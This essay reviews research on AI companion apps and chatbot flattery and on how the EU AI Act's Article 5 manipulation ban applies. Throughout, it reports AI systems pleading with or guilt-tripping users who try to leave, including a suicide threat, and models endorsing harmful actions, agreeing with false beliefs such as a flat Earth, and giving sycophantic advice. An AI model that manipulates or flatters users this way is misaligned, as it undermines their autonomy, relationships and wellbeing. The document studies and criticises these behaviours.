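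Participants were moved by their companions even though they knew they were talking to an AI. One man sent his companion photos of the terrible staff meals at his job, and it replied that it wished it could cook for him. He said that the companion knew she was virtual and he knew it too, "but I still feel that she exists". He wasn't complaining, and it would be wrong to call him deceived on this evidence.

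Chen and Hiniker use the term "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns" for designs that turn people's care for a relationship to the product's advantage. Such designs are older than chatbots. In one earlier example, an on-screen character nudges the user towards some action. With a language model, the character can keep up the pressure for months by talking about the user's life in its own words.

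The idea is useful because it explains how ordinary decency can make users vulnerable. Reassuring an anxious partner and making up after a quarrel are good habits between people, but a companion that always acts anxious or quarrelsome can keep triggering them. However, Chen and Hiniker define these patterns as exploiting the impulse "so that the user will act" in the product's interests, and they repeatedly describe companions as "designed to hold onto" their users. This wording suggests a purpose, which interviews and screenshots can't establish. In the case of ChatGPT's worry about being abandoned, it is easy to believe that nobody at OpenAI had such a purpose.

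Six of the 16 relationships had ended, including those of the woman whose companion threatened suicide and the woman whose Replika made her think again about deleting it, so neither plea kept its user for good. But the pleas frightened one woman and made the other doubt a decision she had already made, and measuring how many minutes users stayed would not capture these harms. Anyone whom a plea had persuaded to stay would be among the ten whose relationships were continuing, and might not describe it as a plea.

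Chen and Hiniker acknowledge that sixteen volunteers, some of whom had already posted about their companions in public, can't show how common any of this is. They add that they saw only the excerpts participants chose to share. Their advice to companies is modest enough to hold despite these limits. They say a companion should let people leave, match the user's level of intimacy instead of always raising it, and stop ending every turn with a question.

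### People who want to stop and find it hard

To study people who struggle to disengage from AI companions, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University analysed 2,782 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 people who had found it hard to give theirs up, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered*. The team calls the problem "addictive intimacy", meaning that the qualities that make these relationships rewarding can also make them difficult to leave. If that is right, pleading may be a smaller part of the problem than it looks, because a companion that is patient, attentive and always available could be hard to give up even if it never pleaded with users to stay.

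Other studies of Reddit describe people in much the same position. In *Technically Love* (2026), users who worried about how their relationships were affecting them generally hesitated to delete their companions, even when they recognised that they might have to for their health. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) includes emotional attachment among its three types. One attraction, mentioned by only three users, was knowing that the chatbot was an AI and could not be hurt, which made it a safe place to unload their feelings.

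Some pleas to departing users come from the app itself rather than its language model. Neuroscience News, reporting on the same addiction research, quotes a message that Character.AI displayed to users who were deleting their accounts, warning that they would lose "the love we shared". 404 Media's *New study reveals the manipulative dark patterns of AI chatbots* describes an app called Cute AI that begs users not to leave the chat and offers them a choice in emotionally loaded terms. A warning on a deletion screen is presumably fixed text that one person wrote and another approved, so the company would find it much harder to disown than a line generated by its model.

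Changes to chatbots have shown how much attached users have to lose. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) reports on a study in which De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from the Replika and ChatGPT forums on Reddit, written in the 30 days before and after a major update. Replika's update removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and ChatGPT's introduced GPT-5, which many users found colder, in August 2025. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT one. People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Of the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in the United States in mid-October 2026, Reddit filled with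 messages from users distressed at the thought of losing their characters, according to Antena 3's *„Tremuram, plângeam, respiram greu”*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Guardian.

People who post on such forums are likely to be heavier users than most, and sad language in a post is not enough to diagnose anyone. No chatbot pleaded with these people either, because the company took the companion away. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient. Still, the posts show why it is risky to extrapolate from Jessie. Participants in the experiment had nothing to lose by clicking the button, whereas someone who would grieve for a companion already has a strong reason to stay, which a plea can appeal to.

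A married Dane in his fifties, whom IBTimes UK calls Martin, began a role-play with a character named Quinn as a kind of interactive action story, not expecting romance. When he later tried to end the relationship it had become, Quinn wrote "Keep me anyway". He knew that a program had generated the messages, but part of him felt that someone he loved was begging him to stay. He left, and afterwards he shook, cried and slept badly. His story can't show how much of that came from the begging and how much from losing Quinn, which would have hurt anyway. To separate the two, researchers would have to recruit people who had had companions for several months, randomly assign the companions to plead or just say goodnight, and follow the users long enough to see who leaves and how they fare. None of these studies did that. The companies that run the apps are best placed to try it, though it would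 be hard to justify doing this to customers like Martin.

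## Whether knowing the source weakens warmth and flattery

In the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, everyone who chatted with Jessie knew she was an AI, so the results can't show how much that knowledge protected participants. Measuring this protection requires keeping a message the same and varying what people believe about its source. Several teams have done this with comforting replies, political arguments and advice about quarrels. Sympathy and agreement are a large part of what companions offer, though none of these messages is a declaration of love from a companion of several months.

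### Praise from the computers of the 1990s

The Stanford researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues studied how people treated ordinary desktop computers long before chatbots could hold a conversation. An essay on this work in Communications of the ACM describes how people were polite to computers, rating a computer more kindly when it asked for the rating itself than when a second computer did. People didn't have to believe that the computer had feelings to treat it this way.

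Experts, too, can describe machines in human terms without noticing. Reeves and Nass (1996) describe a meeting at which a laboratory presented a one-legged hopping robot to computer specialists. The presenters said it could focus its attention, accept punishment and reward, and had a personality. Nobody in the room noticed that these terms came from human psychology.

The experiment closest to this question, Fogg and Nass's *Silicon sycophants* (1997), had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. People in the flattery group knew that the praise had nothing to do with their performance. Compared with people who got neutral feedback, they still felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more. Their responses resembled those of people who believed their praise was sincere.

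The experiment was small, with about fourteen people in each group. It also had no human flatterer for comparison, so the claim that flattery from computers works like flattery from people rests on earlier studies of people. But participants enjoyed the praise even though they had been warned that it was empty, which is a much stronger warning than "You are chatting with an AI".

In a companion experiment, *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer. They also worked longer, did better work and felt happier. There was some sign that people retaliated against unhelpful computers too. If people return favours to a desktop computer, it is not surprising that someone feels she owes a proper goodbye to an AI companion that has listened to her for an hour.

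### A comforting reply with an AI label

Language models sound much more sympathetic than those computers did. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) tested separately the effects of who wrote a reply and who the recipient thought wrote it. Replies written by an AI made people feel more heard than replies written by other people, but recipients felt less heard when they thought an AI had written the reply.

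The two effects roughly cancelled out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes of the experiment that people who knew the true source felt equally heard by an AI and by a human. So the label removed the AI's lead but did not make its sympathy worthless. The same paper cites a study in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited equally whether they believed they were talking to a person or a machine, perhaps because most of the benefit came from talking.

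Other experiments have also found that people rate replies as less empathetic when they believe an AI wrote them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes one in which every reply came from an AI, but researchers randomly labelled some as human. Readers found the replies labelled human more empathetic, but less so the more they suspected that the human had used AI to edit them. The paper's main finding is that people choose empathy from a human even though they rate AI empathy higher, which counts against the expectation that chatbots will replace friends simply because they write better condolences.

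In studies that have measured the effect, believing that an AI was involved tends to lower people's ratings of a message only slightly. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people read medical advice that researchers had labeled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with AI. Readers rated the advice a little over a quarter of a standard deviation lower on both empathy and reliability when they thought an AI was involved. Adding a human to the AI label made no difference to these ratings. The label also did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand, so they were not lowering every rating.

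Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) point to a likely reason for the discount, which is that people see AI as unable to feel or care, and these abilities make support from another person effective. This is good evidence for the defenders of informed users. People do seem to take the absence of feeling into account when they know that a machine wrote the words, so simulated empathy does not work on the average reader exactly as real empathy does.

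Most companion users, however, knew they were downloading an AI, so whatever comfort they get is what remains after that knowledge has reduced it. Readers may also respond coolly because affection tends to look worse to people outside the relationship. Anthis and colleagues showed simulated conversations to 628 Americans, and then to 3,646 people in four countries. Participants found chatbots that claimed feelings or a bond with the user less likable and less trustworthy than chatbots that didn't, but these participants were reading somebody else's conversation.

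### An AI label on an argument

Labelling a message as AI-written seems to weaken an argument less than it weakens an expression of sympathy. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans for their views on one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after they read a message in favour of it. GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing.

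The messages raised support by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. About 95% of the readers who saw the AI label believed it, but the label had no detectable effect on how much their views changed. The change differed by about a tenth of a point from that of readers who saw no label, with a margin of error of under two points either way. Readers who saw the AI label also found the message as accurate as the other groups did and were as willing to share it.

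The comparison with the human expert is slightly less clear. Support rose about one point less under the AI label than under the human expert label. When the researchers excluded people who hadn't believed their label, the gap was about 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. Older people reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one. Still, an expert-sounding text about an obscure policy seems to persuade most people about equally well no matter who they think wrote it.

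This is reasonable, because readers can judge an argument by its evidence without knowing anything about the author. The finding therefore applies less to AI companions, since "I miss you so much" offers no evidence to judge. Gallegos and colleagues expect that a label would weaken personal, human-sounding appeals more. Calling the AI an "expert" may also have made its messages more persuasive.

Earlier results were mixed, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). In one experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. In another, people who were told that advice came from an AI thought the source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Asking people whether an argument is persuasive is different from checking whether it changed their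 minds, and people can think poorly of a source that has just influenced them.

The survey also mentions experiments with messages tailored to each reader's personality. Disclosing that an AI had written them made little difference. This is more worrying for AI companions, which can learn over months of conversation what a particular user likes to hear.

### Flattering advice about a quarrel

The most useful experiment for judging flattery combines these measures. In a preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how often language models side with people who ask for advice and how the advice affects them. They added an experiment on labels in the version published in *Science* (2026).

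The researchers studied approval of the user, which doesn't require agreeing with what she says. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for her, it both contradicts and flatters her. The researchers compared responses from 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, with human advice. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions that included pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

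In a harder test, the researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where the forum had condemned the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The human figure is zero because of how the researchers chose the posts, so it doesn't show that people never side with a wrongdoer. The forum can also be wrong, but siding with half of the people it condemned is clearly lenient.

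In the live experiment, a chatbot's leniency swayed people even though they all knew they were talking to an AI. The 800 participants each discussed a real quarrel of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side felt more in the right than the others, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

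In the label experiment, 801 participants each imagined being the person in the wrong in a quarrel. They read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done, and were told that it came from an AI or from another person, though AI systems had written all the replies. Approval made participants feel about one and a half points more in the right and one point less willing to make amends. Being told that the reply came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference to either result.

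Yet the label did lower people's opinion of the adviser. They trusted the supposed AI less, especially its integrity, rated its reply as worse, and were less inclined to come back to it, although they still followed its advice.

The chatbots in these experiments either approved or disapproved, so part of the gap between the two groups' results may come from the sobering effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. The lack of a statistically significant result for the label also doesn't prove that it had no effect, only that any effect was hard to detect beside the large effect of flattery.

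The table compares the effects of information about the source in four of the experiments. A dash means the main results do not cover that point.

| Experiment | What people were told | Beliefs | Feelings | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogg and Nass, computer praise | The praise has nothing to do with your performance | They rated their own performance higher anyway | They felt better and liked the computer more anyway | – |
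| Yin and colleagues, comforting replies | An AI or a person wrote this | – | They felt less heard by a supposed AI | – |
| Gallegos and colleagues, policy arguments | An AI expert or a human expert wrote this, or nothing | They changed their views about equally | – | They were equally willing to share the message |
| Cheng and colleagues, advice about quarrels | An AI or a person wrote this | They felt equally in the right | They trusted a supposed AI less | They were equally willing to make amends, but less inclined to return to a supposed AI |

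Except in the oldest experiment, the label mainly affects how people feel about the speaker and has little effect on what they then believe about a policy or their own behaviour. The evidence on conduct is the most limited, because people who intend to apologise may not do so. The closest measure of action comes from letters that Cheng and colleagues had people write to the other person in the quarrel. In these letters, 75% of people who had read or heard disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whom the AI had flattered.

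### Why users miss it

Participants often described the flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so many seem to share the view of the survey respondent who trusted AI because it "doesn't have an ego". In the label experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective, but telling people that the adviser was an AI did not by itself strengthen the effect.

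Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and the tone made no difference to how far the reply swayed people's judgment of the quarrel. Tone is therefore a poor clue to flattery, and someone wary of gushing compliments could easily accept the same verdict in neutral language.

Flattery can work even without false statements. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested this with a puzzle in which people had to discover a hidden rule about numbers. The rule was that the numbers were even, but people tend to start with a narrower guess. If someone guesses "multiples of four" and asks for examples between 1 and 100, an agreeable chatbot offers 12, 40 and 64. These numbers fit the person's guess, but they also obey the true rule, so the chatbot has said nothing false.

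The examples still mislead someone who reasons correctly. That range contains 50 even numbers and 25 multiples of four, so a random draw produces 12 with probability 1/50 under the true rule and 1/25 under her guess. By Bayes' theorem, each such example doubles the odds in favour of the guess, and three multiply them by eight. Her mistake is to treat the examples as draws from *p(d | true process)*, the data that the world would produce, when the chatbot drew them from *p(d | h\*)*, the data that her own hypothesis would produce. If it had picked even numbers at random, the probability that at least one of the three contradicted her guess would have been 7/8.

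In the experiment, people who used an ordinary GPT model became about five points more confident between the first round and the third. Of the people who got random examples of the true rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share among those who used GPT. Telling people that the examples came from an AI would not have helped them solve the puzzle, because they needed to know how the AI chose them.

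Real decisions show a similar pattern. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a working paper from July 2026, counts the considerations that a chatbot raises for and against whatever the user is already inclined to do. Even the baseline chatbot, which was not told to flatter, was more likely to raise considerations that supported the user's leaning than ones that opposed it. The researchers ruled out the possibility that users simply leaned towards the side with more arguments. This measurement is more recent than the tests of GPT-4o and its contemporaries, and it detects a subtler kind of flattery, because a chatbot can stop overpraising plans and still leave out the reasons against them.

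Some users notice when a chatbot flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT and found serious concern about its flattery in about 9% and positive feelings about it in about 10%. Some of the people who liked the flattery compared it with the validation that therapists offer. One person who disliked it had been sure that a project would succeed because ChatGPT was so encouraging, realised this too late for it to help much, and felt "foolish" afterwards.

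### The cost of a warm persona

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that a chatbot's warmth is hard to separate from the accuracy of its answers. A user may therefore not be able to treat an AI companion's endearments as part of the fiction and still rely on its factual answers. The researchers rewrote the answers in real chatbot conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same, and trained five language models on the results. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

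The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief along with the question. In one example, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

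Training a model on almost anything can damage it, so the researchers trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same answers. Those models did about as well as before or better. Nearly all the warm models also scored as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The warm models did worse mainly when a good answer conflicted with being agreeable. The researchers found signs of the same trade-off when they only instructed a model to be warm, which is how many companies create a companion's persona.

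All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may combine warmth and accuracy better. The title says only that warmth "can" reduce accuracy, and a company could presumably train a companion to be both kind and correct. But on this evidence, users can't safely assume that a loving persona has no effect on accuracy. Warmth didn't make flattery more convincing in the quarrel experiment, but it may make flattery more frequent. A user who fully understands that the affection is simulated also has no particular reason to suspect that the medical advice is less accurate.

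### Three weeks of agreement

A single conversation can't show how talking to such a chatbot every other day affects someone. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters for three weeks with an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. Including a neutral AI makes this a fairer test of flattery than comparing an agreeable AI only with a disapproving one.

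People with the agreeable AI came to feel almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points on the scale, compared with 0.56 for people with the neutral AI. Those with the agreeable AI were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent just as much time with others. The narrowing gap seemed to explain their lower satisfaction, rather than how well understood they felt by the AI. People may find friends who sometimes disagree with them less satisfying when they compare them with an AI that never does.

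These differences are small, and the measure of social satisfaction was exploratory. But the agreeable AI did not remember earlier conversations or claim to love anyone, so it lacked much of what makes a companion attractive. There is also no sign that the effect weakened with familiarity, since participants felt increasingly understood over the three weeks.

In another of the experiments, 500 people tried all three versions without being told which was which. Of these, 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the agreeable one, usually because it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging version were more likely to say that its advice was the most objective. Defenders of informed users can fairly call this a choice about what kind of conversation to have, but the choice would have been better informed if the researchers had told people which chatbot would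 take their side whatever they said.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. The BBC's headline, cited by Cheng and colleagues, included the word "dangerously". OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of its testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the update because trials with users looked good.

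The users in those trials knew that ChatGPT was an AI, and they preferred the version that OpenAI soon had to remove. Their approval contributed to the problem. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that people rated flattering replies as better and wanted to return to the model that gave them.

Many users did object, and they shared the silliest examples online. This suggests that people can detect flattery when it suddenly becomes absurd, but it is weaker evidence that they can detect the ordinary level, which was present before and after the update. Still, users' complaints led the company to reverse the update within a few days, which no notice that they were talking to an AI could have done.

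OpenAI removed GPT-4o itself only in August, when it released GPT-5. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) describes the distress users felt then.

### Reminding people who already know

Unlike the disclosures in several of these experiments, a repeated reminder tells people something they already know. New York and California nevertheless require some chatbots to remind users regularly that the chatbot is not human, on the theory that people who keep this in mind will become less attached.

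Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, dispute that theory in an opinion paper from February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they point out that people in relationships with chatbots generally know they are talking to a machine and still become strongly attached. They add that many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip about them at school. Since confiding tends to bring people closer, reminding users that their companion is a machine might encourage the attachment that lawmakers want to prevent.

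The two researchers also worry that reminders could cause distress. Some users are comforted by a companion but sad that it isn't a person, and a reminder could deepen that sadness just as the companion is comforting them. Laestadius says that someone who already feels isolated may end up "feeling even more alone". In the most extreme case, the researchers fear, telling a user that a companion is out of reach in this world could prompt suicidal thoughts. They mention a young person whose final message before suicide expressed a wish to join the chatbot.

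The claim that knowledge doesn't prevent attachment is the best supported of these, and it agrees with the accounts of Chen and Hiniker's participants. The claim that reminders deepen attachment is an inference. People may confide more in a machine than in a person, but it doesn't follow that they confide more each time a notice reminds them it is a machine, and many would probably stop reading the notice within days. The fear about suicide deserves to be taken seriously because of the stakes, but there is little evidence that reminders cause it. The researchers themselves present this as a question to investigate. Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, reports that they want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them.

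Reminders are still useful for people who are confused about what they are talking to. A Meta chatbot, for example, assured a 76-year-old man that it was a real woman. For everyone else, the timing of reminders probably matters more than their frequency. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suggest that a reminder could do more harm in a conversation about loneliness than in a less emotional one, and that chatbots should sometimes pause reminders.

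The wording could also change. Cheng and colleagues propose cues that tell users about a chatbot's tendency to agree with them, which many people don't know about. Such cues probably wouldn't have a large effect, since Fogg and Nass's participants knew the praise they received was empty and still thought they had done well.

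## When the AI Act's manipulation ban applies

EU lawmakers wrote the AI Act's manipulation ban, Article 5(1)(a), so that it can protect someone who sees exactly what a chatbot is doing but still responds, as Fogg and Nass's participants responded to an influence they saw through. The ban is narrow in other respects, though, and very little of what an AI companion ordinarily writes would break it.

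The ban applies to companies that put an AI system on the EU market, including companies outside the EU, and to businesses that use one. A company breaks it only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
3. They do this by "appreciably impairing" the person's ability to make an informed decision.
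4. The person therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
5. That decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

This wording comes from the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the text of the Act with that July's changes marked. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is the fullest guide to what the wording means. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle how the Act should be read, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point. The Commission wants the bans read narrowly because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines.

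Someone who writes a possessive AI character as a hobby has no duties under the ban, because the Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. A creator who regularly earns money from characters might not be exempt. The company that runs the character must still comply with the ban. If a hobbyist's character threatens suicide when somebody tries to break up with it, an authority would investigate the company.

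### A manipulative or deceptive technique

Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, like an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. "Please don't leave, I need you!" appears on the screen in plain words, so to fall under the ban it would have to count as manipulative or deceptive. The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques. Without those amendments, an undisguised guilt trip could hardly have broken the ban.

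The European Commission reads the word "purposefully" in the ban as covering both techniques designed to steer people in a way that undermines their autonomy and techniques that "objectively aim" to do so. The ban can therefore apply whatever the company intended, including when a system learns these techniques from human feedback or from training data full of manipulation. A company can rely on the exception for "merely incidental" manipulation only if it has taken suitable steps against any serious harm that was likely.

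This comes close to the philosophers' argument that a company manipulates people if it takes too little care to stop its algorithm from doing so. A company that has read the published audit of farewell messages can hardly say it couldn't foresee such pleas. Still, the Commission is stretching the meaning of "purposeful". A court that took the narrow approach the Commission itself recommends might hold that a technique is purposeful only if a person intended it. The court could also take a middle position, as Klenk's account of function would suggest, and count a plea as purposeful if an automated test kept it because it lengthened conversations, but not if nobody ever tested it.

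The Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category, to which the word "purposefully" does not apply. These techniques present false or misleading information that is designed to deceive people and influence what they do, or has that effect. Telling a user "I exist solely for you" could qualify if the user believes it, and so could praising a bad plan. False statements that a model makes by accident usually don't qualify if the company has warned users about them, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health.

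A company that called flattery an accident of this kind would be making a poor comparison, because a chatbot's factual errors can go in any direction, whereas flattery regularly errs in the user's favour, and developers know why. The Commission lists the "gaming" of human feedback among the ways a system can learn to manipulate.

### Users who notice and still give in

Article 5(1)(a) does not state whether a technique must go unnoticed by the person. *Recital 29* (European Commission), one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, covers techniques people are unaware of, as well as cases in which people are aware of the techniques but "can still be deceived or are not able to control or resist them".

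This sentence shows that, under the Act, users can be manipulated even when they know they are talking to an AI. The recital covers people who don't notice the influence, people who notice it but still believe something false, and people who see through it but give in anyway. These groups match the victims described by the three philosophical views. The relevant awareness is of the technique, and a user who knows that her companion is an AI may not have noticed that it pleads with her whenever she tries to leave. In a footnote on notices that tell people they are dealing with an AI, the Commission accepts that a chatbot's deceptive techniques may sometimes distort behaviour despite the notice, and that the ban could then apply if its other conditions are met.

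The recital supports the pressure view less than it first appears to. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals are not binding. "Not able to resist" is also a strict standard. The patient who took a drug to stay on good terms with his doctor could have refused and would only have felt awkward. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that a guilt trip nobody could resist is coercion, so they could accept the recital's last few words without giving up their theory. The Commission sets a slightly lower standard, covering people who "may not be able to" resist. But a company's lawyers would quote the passage where the Commission contrasts manipulation with persuasion. It describes manipulation as covert in most cases and attributes the person's loss of free choice to a lack of awareness.

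### What it takes to distort a decision

According to the European Commission, a technique materially distorts someone's behaviour only if it has a substantial effect on it. An authority can act if the technique is capable of producing that effect, judging by scientific knowledge and what is known about the system's real-life effects on people. It doesn't have to show that anyone intended the effect, or wait until it has fully appeared.

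Authorities normally ask how the technique would affect an average member of the group concerned. Where the manipulation is highly personalised, the Commission lets them consider a particular individual instead. This matters a good deal for AI companions because an average response doesn't show how a companion affects a woman it has spent two years adapting to. In the farewell experiment, the average participant left Jessie within two minutes.

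The condition about informed decisions is the hardest to apply to a guilt trip. The Commission considers a decision informed if the person understands her options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect her behaviour. Few companion users fully meet that standard, since hardly any know how much a plea to stay tends to delay people. But suppose a user has read the research, wants to go to bed, and stays because closing the app feels cruel. Although she is fully informed, the plea has weakened her ability to act on her decision. The article's wording does not mention that ability.

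The Commission closes this gap by referring to "informed and autonomous decisions", although the word "autonomous" does not appear in the article. A court would probably accept the addition, because otherwise the recital's words about people who cannot resist would apply to almost nobody. Until a court rules, though, a company can plausibly argue that a fully informed user cannot be a victim.

Flattery does not raise this difficulty. If a chatbot tells a user that her plan is brilliant when it has an obvious flaw, she lacks the information she needs about its risks.

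An authority must also show that the person would otherwise have done something else. The Commission counts behaviour as well as decisions, so a user who keeps chatting for another half-hour may qualify even if she never decided to stay. It is usually hard to know what a person would otherwise have done, but the farewell experiment measured this for short delays by comparing participants who got a plea with others who got a neutral goodbye. Nobody has run such an experiment on long-term users. The Commission requires only a plausible causal link, which the Future of Privacy Forum treats as a separate condition.

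### Two companion apps in the guidelines

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Lost time is not listed, though lost sleep could fall under one of these categories. To decide whether a harm is significant, the European Commission looks at how severe and intense it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be undone, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Brief and reversible effects tend to count for less "unless they occur frequently". Recital 29 also mentions harms that accumulate over time, and the Commission says psychological harm in particular may build up before anyone notices it.

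The Commission says the effect on each individual must be significant, so a trivial effect does not become significant because it reaches many users. An app that delays ten million people by half a minute each wastes more than nine years of their time in total, but it does not significantly harm anyone in this sense.

Two of the Commission's examples are companion apps. The first, which illustrates psychological harm under the ban, imitates human speech, behaviour and emotions, and uses emotional cues to influence what users feel and think. Users become emotionally dependent on it and behave as if addicted, which could lead to suicidal behaviour or harm to other people.

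The second app also has a human-like design, and it uses "affective computing", technology that detects or simulates emotions, to be more appealing. This makes its users more engaged. But the app falls outside the ban because it doesn't use other manipulative or deceptive practices that are likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment.

Both companies simulate emotion to keep people interested. Simulated affection is therefore lawful in itself under Article 5(1)(a), and the two apps differ legally because of what else each company does and what happens to its users. This distinction is sensible, but it gives companies limited help in advance, because the same design may comfort most users and make a few ill. The Commission expects companies to look for harm they could reasonably foresee and to take measures against it, such as explaining how the system works, giving users control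 over it and following good industry practice. For a general-purpose chatbot that might manipulate people, it expects these precautions before the product goes on sale.

The examples leave it unclear whether dependence is itself a significant harm or only a cause of one. In the first, dependence leads to the harm, which is suicidal behaviour. The second lists "unhealthy attachment and dependency" alongside serious psychological and physical harm, which suggests that dependence could be enough. Elsewhere the Commission blames addictive design for anxiety, depression and insomnia, so in a severe case an authority could rely on those harms without deciding whether dependence alone is enough.

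Companies would mostly dispute whether their systems caused the harm. Under the guidelines, a company is not responsible for harm that comes from outside the system and that it couldn't foresee, such as a user's depression over events in her life. Since it is unclear from the trials whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people become heavy users, a company could often claim that a customer was unhappy before she started using its product. That defence is weaker for a company that advertises to lonely people, because it can foresee that its customers will be lonely.

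### Persuasion, consent and harmless manipulation

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. The European Commission describes persuasion as open about what the system is for, accurate in the information it gives and respectful of people's freedom to choose, though it may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. An AI companion that encourages a tired student to go to bed resembles persuasion, while a plea that doesn't mention who profits from it resembles manipulation.

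Consent can make many kinds of influence lawful. The Commission would even allow a language-learning program to use subliminal techniques if the learner knew about them and freely agreed. A fan of vampire romances who sets up a jealous AI companion after the company has told her that the companion will try to keep her from leaving is in a similar position, unlike a user who merely accepted the terms of service. Recital 29 also protects ordinary commercial practices, such as advertising, if they comply with other laws.

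Manipulation that does no significant harm is outside the ban too. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The users suffer some temporary stress but end up healthier. If manipulation is hidden influence, the friends who secretly steered a drinker away from martinis manipulated him, but a company whose AI system did the same would not break Article 5(1)(a). A company could therefore admit that its AI companion's farewells are manipulative and still deny that they are illegal.

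### Age, disability and social or economic situation

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", materially distort the person's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It requires no manipulative or deceptive technique. An authority also does not have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, because the lawmakers assumed that people in these groups may already find such decisions harder. A company therefore cannot defend itself under this ban by arguing that a child was perfectly informed.

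The European Commission explicitly excludes loneliness from the vulnerabilities this ban covers, reasoning that anyone may be lonely, so it is not *specific* to a social or economic group. The examples it accepts include extreme poverty, membership of an ethnic or religious minority, migration status and even temporary unemployment. It adds that exploiting loneliness may still break Article 5(1)(a).

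This is a fair reading of the words, but it leaves out loneliness, the weakness that critics such as Muldoon and Parke accuse companion apps of exploiting. It also produces odd distinctions. Article 5(1)(b) would protect a woman who has lost her job and become lonely if the app exploits the effects of her unemployment, but not a woman who became lonely after a divorce.

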